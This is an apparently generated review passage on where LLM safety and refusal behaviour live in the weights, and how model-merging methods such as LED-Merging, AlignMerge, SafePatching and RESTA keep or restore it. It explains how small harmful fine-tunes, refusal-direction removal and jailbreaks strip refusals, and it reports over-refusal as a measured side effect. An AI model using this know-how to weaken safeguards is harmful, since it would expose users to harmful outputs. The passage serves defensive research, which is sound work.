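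Ponkshe and colleagues built two candidate subspaces for each of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One came from the difference between the developer's aligned model and the base model. The other came from the difference between the base model and a copy they had fine-tuned on safe answers from BeaverTails, so that this difference would reflect safety training and little else.

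They extracted the subspaces with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix of weight changes into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. The candidate subspace consists of the top directions. For comparison, they used directions picked at random from the same ranking and the top directions of a random matrix.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, which produced a useful update and a harmful update for each model. They ran four experiments using these updates.

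**Keeping only the part inside the subspace.** They first measured how much of each update lies inside, using the ratio

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

which is 4/5, or 80%, in the two-weight example. If the subspace were specific to safety, E should be high for the harmful update and low for the useful one. In fact it was about the same for both, and about the same in the random subspaces.

The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of each update that lies inside a quarter of the directions. The mathematics columns give the accuracy of models with the useful update. The harm columns give the harmfulness of models with the harmful update, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5.

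| Part of the update kept | Maths, Llama-3.2-1B | Harm, Llama-3.2-1B | Maths, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Harm, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Maths, Llama-2-7B | Harm, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 13% | 2.80 | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Inside a random subspace | 17% | 3.05 | 50% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.91 |
| Inside the top alignment directions | 21% | 3.29 | 53% | 1.80 | 24% | 2.34 |
| All | 36% | 4.07 | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

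The alignment directions made the harmful update more harmful, and the useful update more useful, than random directions did. In the two smaller models, they roughly doubled both effects. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights in these directions has a large effect on behaviour. Alignment training and mathematics training both move the weights along them because this is an efficient way to change what the model writes.

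This is evidence against Safe LoRA's rationale. Models with the projected update were less harmful than models with the full update, but projecting the update onto a random subspace of the same size reduced the harm more.

The results for Llama-2-7B fit the account less well. The alignment directions accounted for about 36% of the harm that the full update added, compared with 10% for random directions. For the update's effect on mathematics, the shares were 40% and 30%. The accuracy differences are only about a point, so this could be noise, but some link between those directions and safety remains possible.

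**Removing the part inside the subspace.** Next they fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% mathematics, and tried to filter out the harm by deleting the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Deleting alignment directions reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. The sizes of these effects are hard to check because the caption of the paper's main table for this experiment describes the opposite operation, keeping the part along the alignment directions.

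A safety subspace might exist outside the top alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different weight updates overlap, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For two single directions, the measure is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if a safety subspace existed, their updates should share it.

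Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the closest pair was useful and harmful fine-tuning. Both started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could be one reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the models safety-tuned for the study, the closest pair was mathematics training and safety training, which started from different weights.

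**Comparing activations.** Finally, they gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. The activations for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped heavily, in some cases more than those for the two harmful datasets overlapped with each other.

This last result is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' findings. The refusal direction is a difference between the averages of two groups of activations, and two groups can vary along almost all the same directions but still have different averages along one of them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such a direction can control refusals in a particular model, but they reject treating it as a stable region of the model that stores only safety.

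Their checks rule out some simpler explanations. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed level throughout, so a loss of general ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%. The results also held for a model with a different kind of safety training and when the researchers projected one layer at a time.

The subspace meant to isolate safety is the weakest part of the study, because the safety tuning used to find it had little effect. That tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's aligned version scores 1.74. A model that learned so little safety may not be a good guide to where safety is stored. The study also covers only linear subspaces, so safety could still be separable in a nonlinear way.

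### Copying refusals by swapping weights

Copying a set of weights into another model is a more direct way to find out what those weights do. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replaced some of the weights in two unaligned models, one Qwen and one Llama, with those from a safety-trained version of each.

Each layer of these models has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each word's numbers separately. The table shows results for the Qwen pair on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The researchers chose only prompts that the safety-trained model refuses and the unaligned model answers, so copying every weight would give about 100 in both columns.

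| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights of layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than copying the attention weights, and the same was true of the Llama pair. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, who found that the weights important for refusals overlap with the generally useful weights less in the MLPs than in attention. But both families have several times more MLP weights than attention weights, and the experiment doesn't correct for this. The two swaps together account for at most 69 of the 100 refusals, so at least 31 needed more than either part alone.

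Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusals are concentrated in the middle of the network, because the MLP weights of layers 8–11 were the first choice whenever they added blocks one at a time. The evidence for this is weaker. Those layers transferred 13 refusals on the 100 harmful prompts, compared with 11 for the next best block. Layers 8–11 are also in the first half of the Qwen model, which transferred only about half as many refusals as the second half. The Llama pair fits their account better, since nearly all of its refusals came from the first half.

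Adding aligned weights didn't always increase refusals. In one test with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, a model with six of the seven aligned MLP blocks refused 24 harmful prompts and 9 harmless ones. Adding the last block changed these counts to 19 and 11, both worse. With 100 harmful prompts, the last block lowered refusals only from 64 to 61, which could easily be chance. Still, the effect of a block depends on which others are present.

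Zong and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that safety is localised. Refusals may be localised, but the over-refusals came from the same region, so a region can account for most of a model's refusals without being a safety subspace.

### Writing refusals into a small circuit

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained a weight change designed to produce refusals and little else, rather than looking for safety already in a model. They worked with six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families and five categories of harm: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual.

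For each category, they first estimated which output channels of the MLPs have the most influence on whether the model continues with a refusal or with an answer. This set of channels, the circuit, contains less than 5% of the model's weights. They then made two fine-tuned copies of the model using the same harmful prompts, one trained to begin with a refusal (W⁺) and the other to begin by complying (W⁻). Only weights in the circuit could change. The final model is

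W′ = W₀ + α(W⁺ − W⁻)

where W₀ is the original model and α is a coefficient. The expression in brackets is a safety vector, but a much narrower one than the difference between a chat model and its base. Both copies learned from the same prompts, so whatever they learned in common cancels in the subtraction.

The original models refused 1.0% to 64.6% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and category, and the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8%. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from a range of 0.4% to 1.4% to a range of 0.6% to 12.8%. The edit worked well on hate and crime, but poorly for some models on health questions, where harmful requests are harder to distinguish from reasonable ones.

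After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6% of the crime prompts and 2.6% of the harmless ones. Other abilities hardly changed. Its mathematics score fell from 84.4% to 83.2%, and its general knowledge score rose from 63.1% to 64.1%.

The choice of channels seems to matter. The same kind of edit to the MLP outputs, when not restricted to a circuit, generally led to more refusals of harmless prompts at a similar level of refusals of harmful ones. This shows that a change trained within the circuit's weights can affect mostly refusals, but not that the circuit serves only refusals.

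The circuits that Kasliwal and colleagues found were dense in the early and final layers and sparse in the middle, whereas Zong and colleagues found the middle layers most important. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Kasliwal and colleagues added the opening words of a refusal or an answer to the prompt and measured effects on the next word, which probably favours the layers that read those opening words and the layers that produce the output. Zong and colleagues looked for weights that make an unaligned model start refusing. Researchers do not yet agree on which layers matter most for refusals, so anyone using a merging method that protects only certain layers would need to test that choice on the models being merged.

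### More than one kind of refusal

Recent work has also complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks that a language model can't do.

The directions were clearly different. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them to the activations similarly made the model refuse more harmful and more harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced short replies expressing confusion.

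Removing directions did reveal a difference on prompts that the models normally refuse. Removing the direction for general safety refusals stopped 14.1% of the refusals in Llama-3-8B, 12.5% in Qwen-7B and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 69.5%, 87.1% and 81.1%, respectively. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular topics and styles.

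It isn't clear how far this conflicts with the findings of Arditi and colleagues, who tested only harmful requests. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction nearly eliminates refusals in several safety categories. That is hard to reconcile with a figure as low as 1.8% for the whole pool, since more than half of the 11 kinds of refusal concern safety or content policy.

*Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, summarises two 2025 studies that support the same conclusion. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusals. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If recognition and refusal are separate, a merge could break either one, and the remedy would depend on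 which one broke.

### What this means for moving safety alone

The sharpest apparent conflict is between Wei and colleagues, who found a small set of safety-specific weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no safety-specific subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much training had changed them. Wei and colleagues first excluded whatever was important for ordinary answers and examined what was left, which could easily be too small to stand out in a ranking by size. They can both be right if the largest parts of an alignment update aren't specific to safety but refusals still depend on a small remainder.

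The safety-specific weights may not work when copied into another model. Suppose that a model refuses when a signal meaning "this is harmful" passes through a particular weight. Setting that weight to zero stops the refusals. But copying it into another model won't cause refusals unless that model produces the same signal in the same place, which may require much of the original model's general capabilities. A direct test would be to copy Wei and colleagues' safety-specific weights into an unaligned model and see whether it begins to refuse. None of these studies ran that test.

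For someone who wants a merge to move safety and nothing else, the results have different consequences:

- **Adding the difference between a chat model and its base** will also move general abilities, and keeping only its largest directions won't fix this. This may be part of why Hu and colleagues saw instruction following collapse when they added extra alignment to a chat model.
- **Protecting safety-critical weights during a merge**, as LED-Merging tries to do, should prevent the merge from overwriting them. The freezing experiment suggests that this helps when the other changes are small and fails when they are large, because the other weights can bypass the protected ones.
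- **Copying whole components**, such as the MLPs of an aligned model, can transfer many refusals but can bring over-refusals with them. Since blocks interact, testing combinations is safer than assuming that more aligned weights are better.
- **The refusal direction** is more useful as a check than as something to merge. One can recompute it in the merged model and see whether harmful and harmless prompts still differ along it. A missing difference would be a warning, but its presence wouldn't prove that the model refuses.

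The most promising approach is to train a narrow safety vector instead of extracting one from a finished chat model. Kasliwal and colleagues combined their edits for two or three categories of harm in Llama-3.2-3B, and each category's refusal rate stayed within about two percentage points of the rate its edit achieved alone. However, they added every edit to the same model it was trained on. In a merge, the safety vector has to work alongside task vectors from other people's fine-tunes, and these may change the signals that its refusals depend on.

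## Merging methods designed to keep refusals

Hammoud and colleagues' search protects refusals by tuning the merging coefficients. Other methods filter the changes that go into the merge, one weight or one direction at a time. A model merged this way can have a low harmful response rate but still have lost skills or refuse harmless requests.

### Giving each weight to one skill

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that merged models lose refusals when safety training and training for another skill change the same weights. Their method lets at most one parent model change each weight. LED stands for locate, elect and disjoint, the method's three steps.

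To locate the weights that matter for a skill, the method runs questions and answers on that skill through a model and scores each weight:

importance = average of |weight × gradient of the loss|

The gradient is how fast the loss changes with the weight. As in Wei and colleagues' experiments, the score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Ma and colleagues call the high-scoring weights "neurons", but the scores are for individual weights. The method scores the weights of the fine-tuned and base models separately.

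The election keeps only the weights that rank near the top in both models. The last step then drops every weight picked for two or more parents. Suppose a layer has six weights, and the election picks weights 1, 2 and 3 for the safety model and 3, 4 and 5 for the mathematics model. The merged model takes the safety model's changes to weights 1 and 2 and the mathematics model's changes to weights 4 and 5. Weights 3 and 6 keep their values from the base model, because weight 3 was picked for both parents and weight 6 for neither.

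All this requires the base model and example questions and answers for every skill, including safety. It also requires computing gradients, which mergekit doesn't do, but it doesn't require training.

The table shows the harmful response rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The Llama merges also include a programming model.

| Model | Harmful, Llama-3-8B | Maths, Llama-3-8B | Harmful, Mistral-7B | Maths, Mistral-7B | Harmful, Llama-2-13B | Maths, Llama-2-13B |
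|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5% | 81.1% | 54.8% | 50.2% | 28.3% | 52.2% |
| Maths model | 42.0% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 75.4% | 45.8% | 64.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0% | 13.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% | 35.0% | 61.6% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 38.3% | 62.9% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% | 16.0% | 50.3% | 4.0% | 46.4% |

LED-Merging gave the lowest harmful response rate in all three families. It also always beat task arithmetic and TIES on SORRY-Bench, a second set of harmful requests. But the merged model was never more than 0.2 points better at GSM8K than the chat model alone, so on this test there was no reason to add the mathematics model. The paper's abstract gives the Llama 3 score of 52.4% as an example of preserving 95% of performance, although it is only 66% of the mathematics model's score. Programming performance held up better, with the Llama 3 merge solving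 44.6% of the tasks in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, compared with 33.6% for the programming model.

LED-Merging's advantage over other methods also varies. Model Stock, an older averaging method, nearly matched it on Llama 3, with a harmful response rate of 23.3% and a GSM8K score of 52.9%. Model Stock did badly on the other two model families, where some of its merges could no longer follow instructions.

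Ma and colleagues tested each step on Mistral. Adding the disjoint step cut the share of harmful requests the merge answered from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also lowered the GSM8K score from 72.9%, close to the mathematics model's, to 50.3%. The step seems to work largely by keeping the mathematics model's changes out. This is expected, because Ma and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues before them, found that safety and other skills share many of their most important weights, especially in the attention layers. Users can choose a different balance between safety and mathematics. Including only a tenth of the chat model's weights cut harmful responses to 7.75% but lowered GSM8K to 42.4%.

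The Mistral merge is much safer than both its parents, which each answer about half of the harmful requests, and keeping mathematics out doesn't explain why. The merge may have combined its parents' refusals well, or it may have become more reluctant to answer anything that sounds dangerous. Ma and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, and they note that a damaged merge can look safe because it no longer answers properly. A reasonable GSM8K score rules out severe damage but not over-refusal, because GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, which there is no reason to refuse.

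### Penalising movement in sensitive directions

AlignMerge (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*) allows every weight to change but penalizes some changes heavily. It measures every change from an instruction-tuned chat model, called the anchor, instead of from the untuned base.

They set the price of a change using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, the Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over many examples. For a small change δ in the weights, the model's predictions shift by about

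½ δᵀFδ

where the shift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If F is 9 for one weight and 1 for another, with no interaction between them, moving the first costs nine times as much as moving the second by the same amount.

AlignMerge computes one Fisher matrix, G, on ordinary tasks and another, F_A, on examples of safe and unsafe answers. The main directions of F_A form what the paper calls the alignment subspace, and P projects a change onto it. The method then looks for the δ that minimises

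Σ wₖ(δ − Δₖ)ᵀG(δ − Δₖ) + a · (Pδ)ᵀF_A(Pδ) + b · [max(0, A_min − A)]²

Δₖ is the k-th parent's difference from the anchor, wₖ is its share of the merge, and a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The first term pulls the merged model towards its parents. The second penalizes movement in the alignment subspace. The third applies only if A, the merged model's alignment score, falls below a chosen minimum.

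The first term alone gives the ordinary weighted average of the parents, whatever G is, so all the protection comes from the two penalties. In a two-weight example, the parents' average change is (1, 1), G treats both weights equally, and F_A is 4 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With a = 1 and no third term, the quantity to minimise is (δ₁ − 1)² + (δ₂ − 1)² + 4δ₁². The solution is δ = (0.2, 1), so the sensitive weight changes by a fifth of the parents' average and the other weight changes by the full amount.

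The second penalty doesn't depend on the direction of the movement, so it penalizes changes that would make the model safer as well as those that would make it less safe. This matters because one of the parent models in the experiments had extra safety training. The penalty also rests on the assumption that the sensitive directions are specific to safety, which the evidence on separability gives reason to doubt.

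The safety data is Anthropic's public set of preferred and rejected answers, with 32,000 examples for Llama-3-8B and fewer for the other models. The task data is Alpaca. After computing the Fisher matrices, AlignMerge runs up to 2,000 optimisation steps, each on 256 prompts. Roy and colleagues put the total compute at 1.3 to 1.8 times that of a plain merge, which is hard to believe because a plain merge processes no prompts, while AlignMerge is closer to a short training run.

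These are the main results for Llama-3-8B:

| Model | AQI (higher is better) | Toxic answers | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.62 | 18.4% | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Better of two task models | 0.57 | 24.1% | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7% | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| Hammoud and colleagues' search | 0.73 | 10.5% | 81.2 | 78.0 |
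| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 82.0 | 79.6 |

On these figures, AlignMerge is nearly as safe as the safety model and scores about a point lower on capability than the better task model. The pattern is similar for Mistral 7B, Qwen 2, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. Removing either penalty from the Llama merge raised the share of toxic answers to about 14%.

The safety measures are weaker than they look. AQI, the Alignment Quality Index, measures how tightly a model's activations for safe and unsafe examples cluster and how far apart the two clusters are. It is also the A in the formula, so AlignMerge partly optimises the score that the paper then reports, and four of the five authors co-wrote the paper that introduced AQI. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses everything could score well on it. The toxicity figures come from an independent classifier, but it detects abusive language,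 so a polite answer to a dangerous request would pass. The most relevant of the three measures is probably an AI judge's alignment rating, which was 7.0 for the plain average and 8.4 for AlignMerge. The main results don't include a refusal rate for either harmful or harmless requests.

Some of the numbers also conflict. The summary for the four other families lists a toxicity rate of 23.4% for plain averaging, but the rates in the detailed tables average 16.9%. With the detailed figures, AlignMerge's advantage shrinks from 14.5 points to about 8. In the Mistral results, the safety model falls below the minimum alignment score 19.2% of the time and the less safe anchor never does, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

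The task models learned only from Alpaca's general instructions, so the experiments don't show whether AlignMerge can combine refusals with a specialist skill such as mathematics. Roy and colleagues also say that no other laboratory has replicated their results. Their comparison gives some outside support to Hammoud and colleagues' search, which more than halved toxic answers relative to plain averaging, but that result comes from the same unreplicated experiments.

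### Merging models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Another approach is to train a separate model for each desired property and merge them. Developers can then adjust the balance between properties after training by changing the merging coefficients. The usual alternative is to train one model on a mixture of data, which requires choosing the proportions in advance and can pull the model in conflicting directions during training.

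Yang, Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025), a separate paper from the 2024 multilingual safety study with the same main title. They tested 12 merging methods and three ways of mixing data, using ten preference datasets and two model families. Their three goals were helpfulness (accurate answers that do the task), honesty (no invented facts) and harmlessness (no toxic or unethical answers).

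They conclude that merging generally balances the three goals better than data mixing. Their merging method, RESM, scored 2% to 5% higher than mixing and 1% to 3% higher than earlier merging methods, so the earlier methods were probably only a little better than mixing. These gains are for the balance of all three goals, so they don't show how much harmlessness improved, and they were reported by the team that developed RESM.

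RESM needs the starting model and one aligned model per goal, but no data at the merging stage. It splits each layer's task vector into ranked directions and adjusts them so that directions from different models interfere less. Models with more unusually large changes in a layer get more influence there. Of a layer's d directions, RESM keeps

k = d × (0.2 + 0.6 × Ω)

where Ω is the share of weights that changed by less than 0.1. If half the weights changed by less than that, the layer keeps 50% of its directions.

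This rule may have less effect than intended. Fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by as much as 0.1. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the whole refusal update to a layer, spread over millions of weights, had a length of only about 1. Unless RESM rescales the changes first, Ω will be close to 1 almost everywhere and every layer will keep about 80% of its directions.

### Over-refusal as a cost of protection

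Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict most directly when a harmless request sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (which just means stopping a program). Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, tried to reduce harmful answers and over-refusal together. Their method, SafePatching, makes two task vectors from one chat model, using the same harmful questions and answers for both:

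- The safety patch comes from a copy trained to make the harmful answers less likely, a form of unlearning.
- The over-refusal patch comes from a copy trained to make them more likely, which wears down its refusals in general.

The two patches would conflict if both were added at full strength. SafePatching therefore scores the weights in each patch with the same importance measure as LED-Merging, and gives priority to weights that matter for the safety patch but not for the over-refusal patch. It also keeps a random selection of the other changes in both patches, drops the rest and rescales what is left, much as DARE does. Then it adds both patches to the chat model, each with its own coefficient. The method requires no reference model other than the chat model and uses no examples of harmless requests.

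The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first column is the harmful response rate on requests not in the training data, averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and MT-Bench scores general conversation out of 10.

| Method | Harmful responses | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 21.0% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 6.01 |
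| Unlearning alone | 10.0% | 35.2% | 38.7% | 4.01 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.5% | 80.8% | 59.7% | 5.72 |
| SafePatching | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 6.14 |

Unlearning alone halved the harmful responses but more than quadrupled refusals on XSTest. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model picks its next word without changing the weights, nearly eliminated harmful responses, but the model refused four out of five harmless requests in XSTest. SafePatching improved on the original model in every column, and its average on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was unchanged at 40.4%.

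Zhao and colleagues used a classifier from earlier research to judge the harmful responses and had a human annotator count the refusals. They report that SafePatching also worked on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral chat models, and that standard merging methods, including task arithmetic and TIES, couldn't resolve the conflict between the two patches. But they added the patches to the model that the patches came from, and a merge with other people's fine-tunes would be a harder test.

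Running XSTest on LED-Merging's Mistral merge would be a cheap way to find out whether it over-refuses.

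## Restoring safety after fine-tuning by merging

Merging can also repair a single model that has lost refusals during fine-tuning. The developer merges the damaged model with a safer relative, usually the aligned chat model it started from, hoping to restore the refusals and keep the new skill. The merge itself takes seconds or minutes, whereas retraining requires safety data and often hours of compute.

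### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusals quickly. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, cite two earlier studies that made ChatGPT unsafe through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using only about 100 harmful questions and answers.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples also damages safety, but the amount varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four chat models on up to five harmless datasets each. In every run, they trained a LoRA adapter for one pass over the data with the same settings. The table gives each original model's refusal rate, averaged over seven public sets of harmful prompts, and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

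| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The same kind of fine-tuning data can harm safety much more in one model than in another. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's safety from 78.1% to 13.6% but hardly changed Qwen3-4B's, so a developer has to measure the damage in each model.

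Measuring the loss of safety isn't straightforward either. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts but only 22.1% of AdvBench prompts. A trained classifier judges the HarmBench answers, while the AdvBench score counts replies that open with a standard refusal phrase. The medically trained model may phrase its refusals differently, so part of the apparent damage could be a change in wording.

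There are a few explanations for why harmless data has this effect. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, attribute it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, point to research suggesting that safety training is shallow and mostly affects the first few words of a reply. These explanations are compatible, since every request in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset gets an answer. The model therefore learns to start answering straight away, and nothing in the training reinforces refusal.

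### Adding a safety vector back

RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic", adds a safety vector S to the weights of the fine-tuned model:

W(repaired) = W(fine-tuned) + γ · S, where S = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

Bhardwaj and colleagues make their unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on 100 harmful questions with answers that comply, so the two models should differ mainly in safety. They avoid the more obvious choice, the base that the chat model came from, because the training that turns a base into a chat model also teaches helpfulness, and S would reflect both helpfulness and safety.

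The reasoning behind the formula is that fine-tuning makes a useful change τ and also takes away some amount λ of the safety vector:

W(fine-tuned) = W(aligned) + τ − λS

W(repaired) = W(aligned) + τ − (λ − γ)S

If fine-tuning removed 0.6 of S and the repair adds 0.5, 0.1 is still missing. If γ is larger than λ, the repaired model has more of S than the aligned model had. No one knows λ for a real model. Given the dispute over whether safety is separable, the damage may not even lie along S. RESTA could still work in that case, because S may push a model towards refusing regardless of how it lost its refusals.

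Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and mathematics. They set γ to 0.5 throughout and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On three public sets of harmful questions, the original model's average harmful response rate was 1.5%. Fine-tuning with adapters raised it to 18.6%. RESTA brought that down to 6.2%, or to 5.1% with a DARE step that drops 30% of the fine-tuning changes. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, raised the rate to 9.2%, and RESTA brought it back to 1.5%.

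The repair was less complete on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions written for the study. With adapters, RESTA lowered the rate from 33.6% to 12.2%, still well above the original model's 2.2%. The 100 questions used to make S came from CatQA, so RESTA should have had an advantage on this test. The model trained on code was the hardest to repair and still answered 20% of the questions. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, the average rate fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original model.

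The models lost little of their new skills when RESTA was applied. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average loss of 2.4% with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. They varied γ in only one model. Its performance stayed close to the fine-tuned level up to γ = 1, and by then its safety had roughly returned to that of the original model.

### Scaling down the fine-tuning update

Farn and colleagues need no safety vector and no harmful data. They average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it started from:

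W(merged) = (1 − λ) · W(aligned) + λ · W(fine-tuned)

Here λ is the share of the fine-tuned model, between 0 and 1. If τ is the change that fine-tuning made to the aligned model, then W(fine-tuned) = W(aligned) + τ, and substituting this gives

W(merged) = (1 − λ) · W(aligned) + λ · W(aligned) + λτ = W(aligned) + λτ

Taking a weighted average of the aligned and fine-tuned models is the same as keeping the aligned model and shrinking the fine-tuning update. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the aligned model and 0.58 after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model's share of the average, λ, is 0.6, the average is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.548. This equals the aligned weight plus 60% of the change, or 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.08. With a LoRA adapter, averaging is the same as reducing the adapter's strength.

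Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks, three times each with different random seeds. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmful response rates come from testing on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The scores for medical advice and tool use measure similarity to reference answers, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Fine-tuned for | Task score, aligned | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, merged | Harmful, aligned | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, merged |
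|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The merged models answered far fewer harmful requests than the fully fine-tuned ones and were slightly better at their tasks. Full fine-tuning may have changed the weights too much. Farn and colleagues also found that the models did better partway through training than at the end, which supports this explanation. Merging also restored most of the general instruction following that Llama 3 had lost.

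Shrinking the fine-tuning update can remove most of the harm without losing any of the skill. If the fine-tuned model has only just left the safety basin that Peng and colleagues described, moving its weights a modest distance back toward the original model can restore most of its refusals.

Merging helped the other two models less. Gemma-2-2B had lost little safety in the first place. For Qwen2.5-7B, merging after reasoning training lowered harmfulness from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% for the aligned model. After tool-use training, the merged model was slightly more harmful than the fine-tuned one (9.4% versus 8.1%).

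Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone. Choosing coefficients that way made safety worse in Hammoud and colleagues' merges. It is less dangerous here because any λ below 1 moves the weights towards a model that refuses well, but it doesn't control how much safety improves. When Farn and colleagues merged the medical Llama models with SLERP instead of linear averaging, the task score was nearly the same (57.9) but the harmful response rate was 24.3%. With DARE, the rate was 23.4%. They probably ended up with a larger λ for these methods, since SLERP and linear averaging tend to give almost the same weights when two models are this close. A developer should therefore test each value of λ on harmful requests as well.

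### Adding alignment to a specialist that never had it

Some specialist models come straight from a base model with no safety training, so there are no refusals to restore. MergeAlign, a method from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, borrows refusals from a chat model with the same base:

W(merged) = W₀ + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

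Here τ(domain) is the specialist minus the base W₀, and τ(alignment) is the chat model minus the base. This is task arithmetic with both coefficients equal to 1.

They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a medical specialist and a finance specialist. For comparison, they also trained the specialists directly on human preference data, using ORPO with LoRA adapters. The table shows average scores on tests of each subject and the percentage of safe answers to 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies.

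| Model | Medicine | Safe answers, medical models | Finance | Safe answers, finance models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
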